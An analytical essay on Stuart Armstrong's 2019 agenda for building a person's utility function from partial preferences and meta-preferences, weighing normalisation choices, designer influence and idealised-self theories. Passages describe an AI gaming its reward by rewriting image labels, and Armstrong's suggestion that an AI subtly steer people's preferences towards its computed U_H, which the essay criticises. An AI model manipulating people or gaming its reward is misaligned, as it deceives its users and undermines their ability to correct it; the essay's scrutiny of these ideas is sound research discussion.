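Before an AI can use a mental model, it has to work out what the model is about. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong's solution is to test whether activity in the brain predicts things outside it. Suppose a researcher labels a pattern of brain activity "hunger", but the pattern occurs only when the person is having sex. The pattern predicts sex rather than meals, so the researcher should change the label.

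This test works less well for judgements that one outcome is better than another. A researcher can check whether a rabbit is present but can't check in the same way whether cake is better for Ruth, and so still has to assume which patterns represent approval.

Most concepts also combine several features that usually occur together, which Armstrong calls a web of connotations. People who want "natural" food often assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If a new product has only some of these features, the AI can consider each one separately, since they apply to unfamiliar products more clearly than "natural" does. Features can stop occurring together in politics too. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia existed but gave little guidance on which side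 to take when it broke up.

### Generalising, scaling and adding

A preference about one film and one friend doesn't rank all possible futures, so the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group into a full preference that does. For example, a fear of muggers might become a general dislike of pain, violence and theft.

Utility has no natural unit, so the AI must put these preferences on a common scale before adding them. Armstrong found no method with all the mathematical properties he wanted. The method he was using in 2019 scores the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. The AI then multiplies each score by the preference's weight and adds the results.

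Suppose someone wants to be both secure and generous. Option A is a secure, well-paid job that leaves little time for other people, and option B is a less secure job that leaves more.

| Option | Security | Generosity | Total with equal weights | Total with generosity weighted 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, A wins. Armstrong expects sums like this to resolve most contradictions, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for instance, could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

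He treats identity preferences, which are about what kind of person to be, differently because he considers them more fragile. A high score on one shouldn't make up for losing nearly all of another. *A theory of human values*, a post that preceded the agenda, combines them using a smoothed minimum, so the total depends mostly on the lowest score. If security and generosity were both identity preferences and the AI took the exact minimum, A would score 0.1 and B would score 0.5, so B would win with equal weights.

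### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

The person may also want to be more generous than they are. This meta-preference raises the weight of generosity without changing either job's score for it. If generosity has weight w, A scores 1.0 + 0.1w and B scores 0.5 + 0.5w, so B wins only if w is above 1.25. If the meta-preference raises w from 1 to 1.5, for example, B wins by 1.25 to 1.15.

Armstrong gave meta-preferences more power in the earlier *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where a higher-level preference always overrode a lower one. He illustrated the levels with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress says there is also cherry. Most people would want their choices not to depend on an option they don't take. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy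 violates the same rule, since they would choose differently if the largest slice were gone. The guest may well approve of this exception, and that approval is a preference one level higher still.

The agenda gives meta-preferences weights instead of automatic priority, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard doesn't have to override a strong love for someone. Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it, and the AI works from the top down.

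The scaling step can itself cause a reversal like Morgenbesser's. Suppose the AI discovers that a job twice as secure as A is possible, although the person can't get it. That job now scores 1.0 for security, so A's security score falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.25, assuming the average barely moves. With equal weights, A totals 0.6 and B totals 0.75, so B now wins even though neither job has changed.

People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more, or value simplicity. The AI first combines these preferences using the standard method, then uses the result to adjust how it combines everything else. Armstrong lets these preferences affect the process but not determine its outcome, so "give simple preferences extra weight" is acceptable but "U_H should be simple" is not. The AI uses the standard method first partly to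 prevent loops. A wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it could otherwise keep increasing its own weight.

Armstrong accepts that different versions of the procedure would give different results. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines someone torn between two moral theories, one concerned with total welfare and the other with average welfare. An AI that weighted them 50–50 would create a very different future from one that weighted them 45–55, and each future would seem very bad by the other AI's standard. But most people who feel evenly divided can't tell the two weightings apart, so Armstrong expects them to find the two futures about equally good. He gives up a unique answer in the hope that all the answers will be acceptable. To check this, he needs a standard other than U_H for judging futures, and he offers only an informal one, the person's present preferences.

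### How the procedure treats the defects

Armstrong describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. He considers the first three relatively easy to deal with.

Armstrong deals with changing preferences by building U_H for one moment, t, or a short period around it. This keeps conflicts between Monday's and Tuesday's preferences out of U_H, but someone has to choose t. A worker ordering next week's snack might have one U_H after lunch and another in the late afternoon. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the effect of passing moods, but Armstrong notes that it would also allow more manipulation and drift.

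An AI that maximises a utility function while still learning it may benefit from manipulating the answers it learns from. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that are indifferent to changes in their values. Such an agent maximises one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. The 2019 agenda similarly relies on removing the AI's incentive to influence what it learns.

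Mental models are meant to be better evidence than choices, and they are when someone acts against their own judgement. They help less when the judgement itself varies with the question, as the students' valuations of a mug did. The seller's and the chooser's judgements both fit Armstrong's definition of partial preferences, so the AI would still have to decide how to combine them.

The procedure adds up numbers, which always gives a ranking without cycles, so it guarantees that some utility function exists. Training a reward model also guarantees a single scale, but U_H reflects more about the person, including which of their own preferences they would like to weaken.

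Armstrong worries most about underdefined preferences. Suppose an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator. People think they should resist tyranny and vote out bad governments. This situation has features of both, and many people have no preference about it until events force them to form one. Their preference may then depend on which features they noticed first. Armstrong's stranger example is a subspecies of humans bred to want to be slaves, although they don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume that the slaves are unwilling, so it isn't clear how those objections apply here.

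The agenda fills these gaps by extending existing preferences, but Armstrong also wants an AI to avoid futures in which moral categories break down. He thinks large losses are more likely than large gains in such futures. Avoiding them would still allow great changes. He counts the world of *Star Trek* as familiar, for example, because its stories are about problems people today can understand.

### Why end with a utility function?

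Armstrong turns these untidy preferences into a utility function because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other goals when an agent can modify itself, and easier to transfer to other agents and situations.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong starts the argument for stability with a money pump. He describes someone who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie. They might repeat the cycle once, but they will notice it and stop. The dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong thinks this kind of pressure will push people towards having utility functions, especially once they can alter their own minds. He points to investment bankers who have trained themselves to maximise expected money within a certain range. He would rather choose a good utility function at the start than let people drift into one.

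The dessert example gives this argument only limited support. The person avoids further losses by noticing the cycle, without ranking every possible dessert. The bankers compare outcomes in a single currency, but people usually can't compare security and generosity that way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the wider assumption that people and AI systems ought to maximise expected utility. It also objects that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

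Lucas Perry, who conducted the interview, suggested that someone might want their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. Armstrong replied that a utility function could include the order. It could also represent a strict moral code, by giving 1 to a life that breaks no rules and 0 to every other life. But this flexibility weakens the argument for stability, because if a utility function can represent preferences that vary with every new experience, having one doesn't ensure that a person's preferences or behaviour will settle down.

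Stability is also a drawback if U_H is wrong. A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy reliably. The commenter also thought many people had terrible meta-preferences, and Armstrong replied that he would give those people's ordinary preferences more weight. He also argued that people's values will probably become fixed in the near future anyway, so the choice is between fixing them deliberately and leaving it to chance. If that prediction is wrong, there is less reason to fix them now.

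As for portability, a utility function that ranks every possible world-history covers new situations by definition. How well it ranks them depends on how the AI extended the partial preferences, and Armstrong considers this extension the hardest part of the procedure.

### Problems Armstrong raises himself

Some preferences refer to themselves. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. The standard procedure excludes such cases by letting each meta-preference refer only to those below it. Armstrong thinks methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty could deal with the formal paradoxes.

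Armstrong is more concerned about a form of self-reference that nearly everyone has. When an AI tells people what they really want, they tend to reject the answer simply because it came from a machine. He compares this to one of Gödel's self-referential statements, since by this standard the best synthesis is always one that the AI didn't use. Improving the procedure therefore can't satisfy someone who objects to having any procedure applied to them.

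Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing U_H, so that they have more reason to accept it. He also suggests that, if U_H seemed safe, people might want the AI to subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. One reader objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more, and asked why people couldn't change their U_H when they wanted to. Such manipulation also fits badly with the agenda's efforts to keep the AI from influencing the preferences it learns.

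U_H can also preserve cruelty. The procedure corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs, but a cruel person who has no wish to be otherwise will have a cruel U_H. Armstrong proposes removing preferences for others to suffer when combining different people's utility functions, which would protect other people but leave the cruel person's own U_H unchanged. *Combining individual preference utility functions* points out that many preferences concern other people's behaviour or experiences, including wishes to spread a religion or a culture, so adding everyone's utilities has disadvantages. Armstrong would keep a chess player's pleasure in an opponent's defeat and exclude a wish to lower someone slowly into boiling acid, but he doesn't know where the boundary lies.

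The last problem is that U_H is fixed, whereas many people want their values to keep improving. A fixed function allows some improvement. For example, someone who wants whatever makes humanity flourish could become an anarchist after learning that anarchism works best, without changing what they ultimately want. Armstrong also considers making people gradually less selfish, but calls this a cheat because the final values are already known. Letting values change freely within certain limits would be closer to real moral growth, but he has no definition of improvement that separates it from random drift. He told Perry that moral growth and people's rejection of assigned values were the conceptual problems that worried him most.

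### Objections from readers

One reader of the agenda valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to turn this into a preference over all possible universes. That would require deciding whether any given physical system contains a mind having a good experience. The reader called this a very hard philosophical problem and couldn't see how standard machine learning could solve it. Since people seem to approach such questions by doing philosophy, the reader suggested working out what doing philosophy involves and teaching it to an AI.

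Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to symbol grounding and its webs of connotations, not to the later step of generalising preferences. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. But moving the problem to an earlier step doesn't make it easier. Armstrong tests whether a concept is grounded by checking whether it predicts something observable, and nobody may be able to observe whether an unfamiliar system is having a good experience. If the system talks like a human but has nothing resembling a brain, the usual connotations of consciousness conflict, and the person whose preferences are being learned may have no existing preference about which should count.

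*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the procedure has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with more computing power did better. When Perry raised a similar point, Armstrong answered that researchers can check whether a model has recognised an image. There is no correct U_H to compare with the AI's result, so more data can't show how much to simplify someone's preferences. This is a good reason to state some assumptions explicitly, but it also means that nobody can test whether those assumptions are right the way they can test an image classifier.

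The same post questions whether people are reliable about meta-preferences, because they often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI adopted them. It also suggests that much of the difficulty may lie in extracting partial preferences, since the AI must recover both a person's judgement and the mental model behind it. Armstrong agrees that this stage matters most, although he says readers have stronger opinions about how to combine the preferences.

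### A robot with untidy preferences

Armstrong gave his approach a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods. Later in 2019 he worked through most of the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The model is an imaginary robot that takes blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. It would rather have a red cube in the right bin than on the floor, and on the floor than in the wrong bin. It has similar but weaker preferences about blue eggs.

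Adding these preferences gives sensible rewards for sorting but an odd result for the conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but its preferences don't determine whether an egg is better on the belt or on the floor. The procedure fills this gap by giving the belt positions and the floor positions the same average value, zero. If the belt has four squares and each step along it lowers an egg's value by one, the squares are worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. An egg on the first square therefore counts as better than an egg on the floor, although the robot had no such preference. Armstrong admits that common-sense values would start at zero and go down.

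The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, and it is strong enough to reduce the weight of the belt preferences to zero. This removes the odd values, which would otherwise have stayed in the utility function. The example shows that a convention can turn a missing preference into a definite one, and that a person who happens to have the right meta-preference can avoid the result.

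When purple objects arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red or partly blue, or sort them into two spare bins between the others. Its original preferences allow all three. Armstrong says the choice would depend on how the machine learning system generalises, on the designer's defaults, or on further meta-preferences. He wrote the robot's preferences by hand and assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise which differences were unimportant. The model demonstrates the arithmetic, but not that an AI could find partial preferences in a person.

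### From preferences to concepts

Armstrong later concentrated on how to extend concepts to new situations. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI can get its reward by recognising either the face or the word. If it then learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the face and the word no longer match and to generate several possible meanings of the reward.

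The AI can't always tell from its training data how many candidates there are. Armstrong's group used images of one handwritten digit above another identical one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. An algorithm could use any curve in either digit, so it has hundreds of features to choose from. New images in which the upper and lower digits differ show which features are worth separating.

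Armstrong expects that some human values, like some old concepts, will have one clear successor and that others will have more than one. A car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour, but temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. As an example of success, he cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which extended a principle well beyond what its authors intended. He told AXRP that there is no true essence of human value to find, so no theory shows that extending people's values must succeed or that it must fail. He thought researchers would learn more from experiments than from theory.

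Others have continued to look for a principled way to infer people's preferences. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes a method of modelling people that would include their preferences about how an AI models them. The aim is close to Armstrong's, but the hope is to replace ad hoc choices with an understanding of what makes a good model of a person.

### Inferring values from other values

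*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) returns to the problem of unfamiliar outcomes. It observes that people can predict many of a stranger's preferences without seeing any relevant behaviour. Almost anyone would guess that a French president's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because a scorpion threatens their health. An AI could make similar predictions if it knew which things people value as a means to other things.

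The paper defines the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and avoiding it a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The expected value is −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without it. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 1.5 to her. If flu disappeared, it would be worth nothing.

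An ordinary utility function could record that Miriam values both vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values vaccination because it prevents flu. An AI that learned only these two values might keep vaccinating her after flu had disappeared. Armstrong's case for portability would therefore be stronger if the procedure also kept the reasons behind each preference. The procedure also lets an AI infer that people would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe, since it would destroy things they already value.

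So far this proposal consists of a formula and simple examples, and it has not been tested in a working system. It works best when a new outcome helps or harms something whose value the AI has already learned. It helps less with the reader's question about conscious experience, because someone who values good experiences for their own sake may still not know which systems have them. It also doesn't settle the choice between the two jobs. If the person values security and generosity for their own sakes, the AI can calculate how much of each a job would provide, but it still has to learn from the person how much one is worth relative to the other, and they may never have decided.

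## Whether the procedure imports its designer's values

Building U_H requires choices that the person's preferences don't settle, and different choices give different utility functions. For example, someone may never have decided how much generosity to give up for security, but their U_H will still include a trade-off between the two. If that trade-off doesn't come from the person, it comes from the procedure, which someone else designed. The worry is that the function the AI maximises therefore depends partly on the designer's choices, and to that extent expresses the designer's values instead of the person's.

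The last step doesn't quite follow, because a designer could settle a choice by tossing a coin, and the result would then depend on the toss without expressing anyone's values. So it matters how much the choices change the result and why the designer made them.

### What the designer has to choose

Armstrong's 2019 agenda contains at least six choices of this kind.

| Choice | Armstrong's default | An alternative |
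| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a preference | A judgement within a mental model | What the person does, or what they say |
| Which questions the AI may ask | Short ones that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind | Long discussions |
| How to treat extreme cases | Give them less weight | Trust the person's own confidence |
| How to put preferences on one scale | The best outcome scores 1 and the average scores 0 | The best scores 1 and the worst scores 0 |
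| How to combine them | Add most of them, but use a smoothed minimum for identity preferences | Add all of them |
| How to order meta-preferences | Work from the top down, with weights at each level | Let a higher level always overrule a lower one |

Even the first row rests on the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges. With two options in each row, there are 64 versions of the procedure, though many of them would probably produce mostly the same results.

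In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner, who wrote the post, gives a general reason why more data can't remove such choices. A set of examples never determines how to generalise beyond them. Image classifiers, for instance, often do better on new pictures if engineers train them with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout works because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and the boundaries people care about are usually smooth. That knowledge came from the engineers rather than the pictures. Steiner expects that people will have to supply the equivalent knowledge about values, and that this will be hard work.

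A commenter thought the work could be easy. The AI would find every generalisation that seems reasonable, invent cases where they give different results, and ask people about those cases until few remained. This would probably settle many everyday questions. But somebody has to decide which generalisations seem reasonable, and Steiner doubted that people's answers about strange cases would be principled or even consistent.

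### Two towns and a view of Saturn

A small example shows how much the choices can matter. Suppose someone deciding between two towns cares equally about scenery and being near friends. On scales from 0 to 10, town A scores 8 for scenery and 3 for friends, and town B scores 2 and 6. If the AI divides each score by 10, the range of its scale, and adds the results, A gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and B gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

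Suppose the AI also asks the person to imagine living in orbit around Saturn, and they score the scenery there at 100. Armstrong's rules allow short questions like this. The scenery scale now runs from 0 to 100, so A gets 0.08 + 0.3 = 0.38 and B gets 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.62, and the AI would send the person to B because it asked about a place where they will never live.

| Method | Town A | Town B | Winner |
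| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the range and add | 1.10 | 0.80 | A |
| The same, after the Saturn question | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| Score the best place 1 and the average place 0, then add | 0.03 | 0.11 | B |
| Divide by the range and take the minimum | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| The same, after the Saturn question | 0.08 | 0.02 | A |

The third row uses Armstrong's own scale, leaves Saturn out, and assumes that the average place scores 1 for scenery and 6 for friends. The last two rows are close to what Armstrong would do if both preferences were identity preferences, so deciding whether someone's attachment to their friends is part of who they are could determine where they live.

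The sums differ because each method sets a different exchange rate between friends points and scenery points. Choosing A over B gains 6 points for scenery and loses 3 for friends, so A wins only if a friends point is worth less than two scenery points. Dividing by the range sets the rate at 1 before the Saturn question and 10 after it. Armstrong's scale sets it at 2.25.

Armstrong would discount a case as extreme as Saturn, but he doesn't specify by how much in the agenda. If the AI reduced Saturn's score from 100 to 15, the rate would be 1.5 and A would win, but if it reduced the score only to 25, B would win.

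Mathematics gives little basis for choosing a scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* gives several ways of scaling utility functions, all of which satisfy the same four basic axioms, including continuity and symmetry. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets each as a measure of how much utility a person would give up to avoid something. Scaling by the best and worst outcomes measures how much they would give up to stop a nemesis, who wants exactly the opposite, from making all the decisions. Scaling by the best and the average measures how much they would give up to avoid leaving the decisions to chance. Both are sensible ways to measure how much someone cares.

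There are objections to each. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter, and that using it may invite extortion. Using the average requires someone to decide what to average over. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* still favours the idea behind the average but concedes that a "random policy" isn't well defined. Averaging over a list of outcomes has the same difficulty. Suppose the only two outcomes score 0 and 10, so the average is 5. If someone splits the better outcome into two versions of the same town, one with blue buses and one with green, the average rises to about 6.7. The gap between best and average falls from 5 to about 3.3, so the person's preference counts for 50% more, although they don't care about the colour of the buses.

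Armstrong answers that the person's own mental exchange rate should ultimately decide. This is clearly better than any formula when the person has a stable rate, but the rate could depend on how the AI asks for it. If the wording changed the rate as much as being a seller changed the price people put on a mug, someone who gave a rate of 1.5 under one wording would give about 3.4 under the other, and would end up in a different town.

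### What Armstrong concedes

Armstrong accepts most of this. In the agenda, he calls the definition of a preference a normative assumption that "the universe does not compel us" to make, and says the method rests on a small number of arbitrary choices. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that many of the defaults reflect his worry about oversimplifying people and his doubts about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. He also expected researchers to inject some of their own judgements when matching patterns in the brain to concepts, but thought this need not do much harm because people interpret one another so similarly.

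He also warns designers to keep their own meta-preferences about the synthesis separate from the subject's. He says they should either let the subject's views change the method automatically or recognise that they are overriding those views. He thinks some overriding may be inevitable, because most people have never thought deeply about how to combine their preferences.

The dispute is therefore about whether the designer's influence is harmful, and Armstrong's main defence is that it needn't be.

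### Is every reasonable version good enough?

Armstrong expects different versions of the procedure to recommend very different futures, all of which avoid disaster. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, posted in August 2019, he imagines that an AI maximises

U(q) = qUₚ + (1 − q)Uₕ,

where Uₚ measures how far a person gets what they prefer, Uₕ measures how much pleasure they feel, and q is a number between 0 and 1. At q = 5%, he says, people would be happy and would get what they prefer whenever it didn't make them unhappy. At 95%, they would get whatever they prefer unless it made them extremely miserable. He thinks few people would risk the survival of the universe to move q within this range. At q = 0, by contrast, they would be happy but their wishes would count for nothing, which he considers a clear disaster. At q = 1 they might be permanently miserable.

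A reader asked why q = 5% isn't close enough to zero to be a disaster too; if moving from q = 1 to q = 5% halved Uₚ, and Uₚ were the correct utility function, the loss would be as bad as a 50% chance of human extinction. Armstrong replied that no value of q is correct, because people are a mixture of both. He argued that people mind losing a preference altogether much more than they welcome gaining one, so what matters is that each preference has some influence on the future. He admitted that this was still too vague.

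It is vague partly because a positive weight doesn't guarantee any influence. Suppose the AI has a fixed budget, spends a share x on what people prefer and the rest on pleasure, and gets returns in proportion to what it spends. Then

U(q) = qx + (1 − q)(1 − x).

For any q below 50%, the AI does best by setting x = 0, so a weight of 5%, or even 49%, has the same result as no weight. If returns diminish, so that each good grows with the square root of the money spent on it, the AI at q = 5% spends about 0.3% of the budget on preferences, and Uₚ reaches about 5% of its maximum. If the AI maximised the smaller of the two goods instead of their sum, it would split the budget equally in both cases.

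Armstrong suggests in the same exchange that a smoothed minimum might be better than a sum. Using one would make the robustness claim more plausible, but it would also settle one of the disputed choices in advance. His claim is also easier to accept when satisfying a preference doesn't reduce pleasure, since the AI would then have no reason to neglect it.

Armstrong's further safeguard is to include very general preferences in the procedure. Someone's wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth might combine badly and seem to favour killing everyone, but a strong preference against killing everyone would count against that. He also argues that a capable AI would notice any failure that people would notice. If an AI ended all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful, people could easily see that hardly anyone wants total loneliness, and so could the AI. A reader pointed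 out that the AI's intelligence can't show that the synthesis procedure is sound, because the procedure defines what the AI should want. Armstrong's argument assumes the ideal procedure and addresses only how well an AI could approximate it, so it doesn't help to choose between rival procedures.

Whether all the versions avoid disaster also depends on what counts as one. Armstrong notes that it seems perverse to judge U_H by anything except the person's preferences, which U_H is supposed to contain already. He therefore allows some judgements that the formal procedure can't capture. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is a disaster, so the designer's judgement makes little difference there. But neither town is a disaster for the person choosing between them. Even if Armstrong is right about disasters, the designer still helps select one acceptable future from many that differ enormously,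 and the people who live in it may care a great deal which one they get.

### Letting the person choose the method

A designer could let the person settle the disputed choices. Armstrong says that strong meta-preferences will override his defaults, and in simple cases this works. For example, his procedure doesn't favour long-term preferences over short-term ones by default, so wanting to be thin doesn't automatically outweigh wanting a slice of cake. But many people would like their long-term preferences to count for more, and for them the procedure gives those preferences more weight.

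The difficulty comes when someone's preferences about the method conflict. Suppose a person has six mild preferences, each with a weight of 1, for adding up weights whenever preferences disagree. They also have one strong preference, with a weight of 4, for following whichever single preference is strongest. The first method wins by 6 to 4 if the AI adds up the weights, but the second wins if the AI follows the strongest preference. The AI therefore can't use the person's preferences to choose between the methods unless it already has a method. The same problem would arise for any preference about how to settle this conflict.

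Armstrong stops the regress with a standard method that combines the highest-level preferences first. He would let meta-preferences determine more of the process if someone found a way to do this that always reached an answer and didn't let some preferences strengthen themselves through feedback. Both methods in the example always reach an answer, so we can't use the first condition to choose between them. The regress would be harmless if every plausible starting method led to the same final one, which may be the case for some people. But people with no views about synthesis, probably the majority, would get the defaults.

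Steiner doubts that people are reliable about meta-preferences, and says that the more steps of meta-reasoning an untrusted AI takes, the less he trusts it. He traces the problem to the procedure's design, which collects preferences through separate short questions. He compares these to modules with amnesia, because each question is answered without regard to the others and something else has to make the answers consistent. Armstrong uses meta-preferences for this, so mistakes in them can spread to all the lower-level preferences. Steiner would prefer the AI to make the answers consistent by building an explicit model of the person.

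That would reduce reliance on what people say about reasoning, but the AI would still need a standard for judging which model of a person is better. Steiner wrote that researchers did not yet know enough to supply that standard. He compared them to engineers designing a dam before they had studied water and concrete.

### No true preferences to betray

The objection seems to assume that a person has real preferences and that the designer's choices distort them. A commenter on the agenda rejected this, arguing that human beings are physical systems and that preferences appear only when someone describes those systems at a suitable level of detail. On this view, U_H exists in the AI's model of the person, not in the person, and once the model and the procedure are fixed, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. The commenter said the aim should be to model people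 as they want to be modelled, and Armstrong agreed. The commenter also worried that starting every explanation by saying that people don't have actual preferences would be a public relations problem, and Armstrong suggested saying that they don't have consistent ones.

Steiner developed a similar position in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a sequence about value learning. He argues that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could draw different conclusions about what the person wants. Several of these conclusions can be acceptable at once, so an AI shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about one hidden truth. In an example from his earlier discussion, one model describes a person as wanting to be healthy, and another describes them as wanting their organs to stay in a certain condition. With present medicine, acting on either model leads to much the same choices.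 If replacing most of the body with machinery became safe, doing so might be right under the first model but not under the second.

An AI can be misaligned with people even if there is no fact about what they want overall, so the objection that this view eliminates the alignment problem fails. A model on which an ordinary person wants to be tortured is wrong even if several better models are equally good. Steiner also describes ways for an AI to behave badly that don't depend on a single true set of values. It could model people in ways they disapprove of, resolve disagreements between models in ways they dislike, or change the world so much that nobody can sensibly describe people as having preferences any more. He accepts that the first of these is circular, because the AI has to model people to learn how they want to be modelled.

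If Steiner is right, the designer can't be accused of replacing someone's one true utility function with another. But the designer has more discretion, because the facts about the person leave several acceptable models and someone has to decide how to use them. Steiner wants people's meta-preferences to guide that decision. In 2019 he doubted that people were reliable about such things, and his later post lists as unsolved problems both learning people's higher-order preferences and turning them into changes in the procedure.

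### Unavoidable choices and smuggled ones

"Any method has to make a lot of choices," Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute, and he writes his down so that others can see them. Writing them down doesn't make them neutral, but it does let other people object to them. The alternatives he has in mind also require choices, since a developer who trains a large neural network on human judgements has to decide which judgements to collect and how strongly the training should favour simple explanations. These decisions are harder to see in a training run than in a list of rules.

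A designer can't avoid a choice if the procedure gives no answer without it. The AI can't add a person's preferences until they are on a common scale, and if the person has no exchange rate between them, the designer isn't overruling the person by supplying one. A designer smuggles in a choice if it replaces a view the person already holds or presents a value judgement as a technical need. The procedure needs some scale, but a designer who chose one because it sent people to the prettier town would still be smuggling in a value judgement.

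Some of Armstrong's defaults go beyond what the procedure needs. He gives ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value because people's judgements about them are less reliable, but this tilts U_H against radical change even for someone who longs for it. He separates identity preferences from other preferences because an AI could sacrifice something fragile by mistake, and says designers should do this even if their own preferences don't distinguish the two so sharply. He also excludes the preference that U_H should be simple, which a philosopher might hold sincerely, because preferences for simplicity can reinforce themselves. How reliable people's judgements are is mostly a question of evidence. The case for protecting identity also depends on how bad it would be to lose part of someone's identity compared with missing a large gain elsewhere, and people disagree about that.

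The word "smuggled" is unfair to Armstrong because he states these choices openly. It would better describe an AI company that used the same defaults and told its customers that U_H was simply what they wanted.

Openness is most useful if someone then compares the options. Steiner asks anyone with a favourite way of detecting values to explain how it models people and compare it with some reasonable alternatives. Armstrong wants researchers to run the synthesis in complicated toy environments and check the results against what they expected. He also told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change to the process would lead to a disaster, something has gone wrong with the whole approach. A researcher could therefore test his claim about robustness, at least in part, by collecting one person's preferences, running several versions of the procedure on them, and showing the person where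 the recommendations differ.

Nobody appears to have done this. The closest thing to a trial is the egg-sorting robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. Working through that example led Armstrong to think there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in his agenda. The robot's preferences were invented, so the model can't show whether a real person would find the different results equally acceptable.

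### Steering people towards U_H

A person's reaction to U_H would be some of the best evidence about whether the designer's values had affected it. Armstrong expects people to reject U_H simply because it comes from a machine, so he suggests that an AI might subtly move their preferences towards a safe U_H. Doing this would destroy the evidence that their reactions provide.

Sometimes that would be their only reason, but the AI couldn't easily tell this apart from a response to a real error. Suppose the AI recommends town B because of the Saturn question, and the person says they would rather live in A. This could be stubbornness or a correct objection to the scale. If the AI nudges them until they like B, they will approve of a result that the designer's choice produced. An AI built with the other scale could nudge the same person until they liked A. Either way they would end up agreeing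 with their AI, so their agreement would give no reason to trust either scale.

Armstrong limits the suggestion to cases where people are confident that U_H is fairly safe, and he expects people's other preferences to rule out rewriting them by force. Neither condition deals with the towns, since both towns are safe and the nudging is gentle. He also suggests, crediting Tim Genewein, that the AI propose a first U_H and revise it in response to what people say. Someone who preferred A could then object to the Saturn question, and the AI could drop it or give it less weight. The order of the AI's proposals might still influence people, but they could reject a designer's choice before the AI acted on it.

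## Which version of the person decides: the present, later or idealised self

Someone who rejects the utility function an AI has built for them may have found a mistake in it, or may be objecting to something they would accept if they understood it better. To tell which, a designer has to decide whether to defer to the person as they are now, as they will be in ten years, or as they would be if they knew far more and had time to think. Each of these versions might approve of a different function.

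### What a better-informed person would want

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is gin. Ideal-adviser theories generalise from cases like this, holding that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two lives or pleasures is the one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton later developed versions of it.

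Information can add wants as well as remove them. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, describes someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it if they tried it. Most versions of the theory imply that kiwi fruit is already good for them.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar target for an AI acting on behalf of all humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that anyone could put real people into such a state (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, 2024). They compare the proposal to the philosopher Roderick Firth's theory of an ideal observer, who has to be omniscient.

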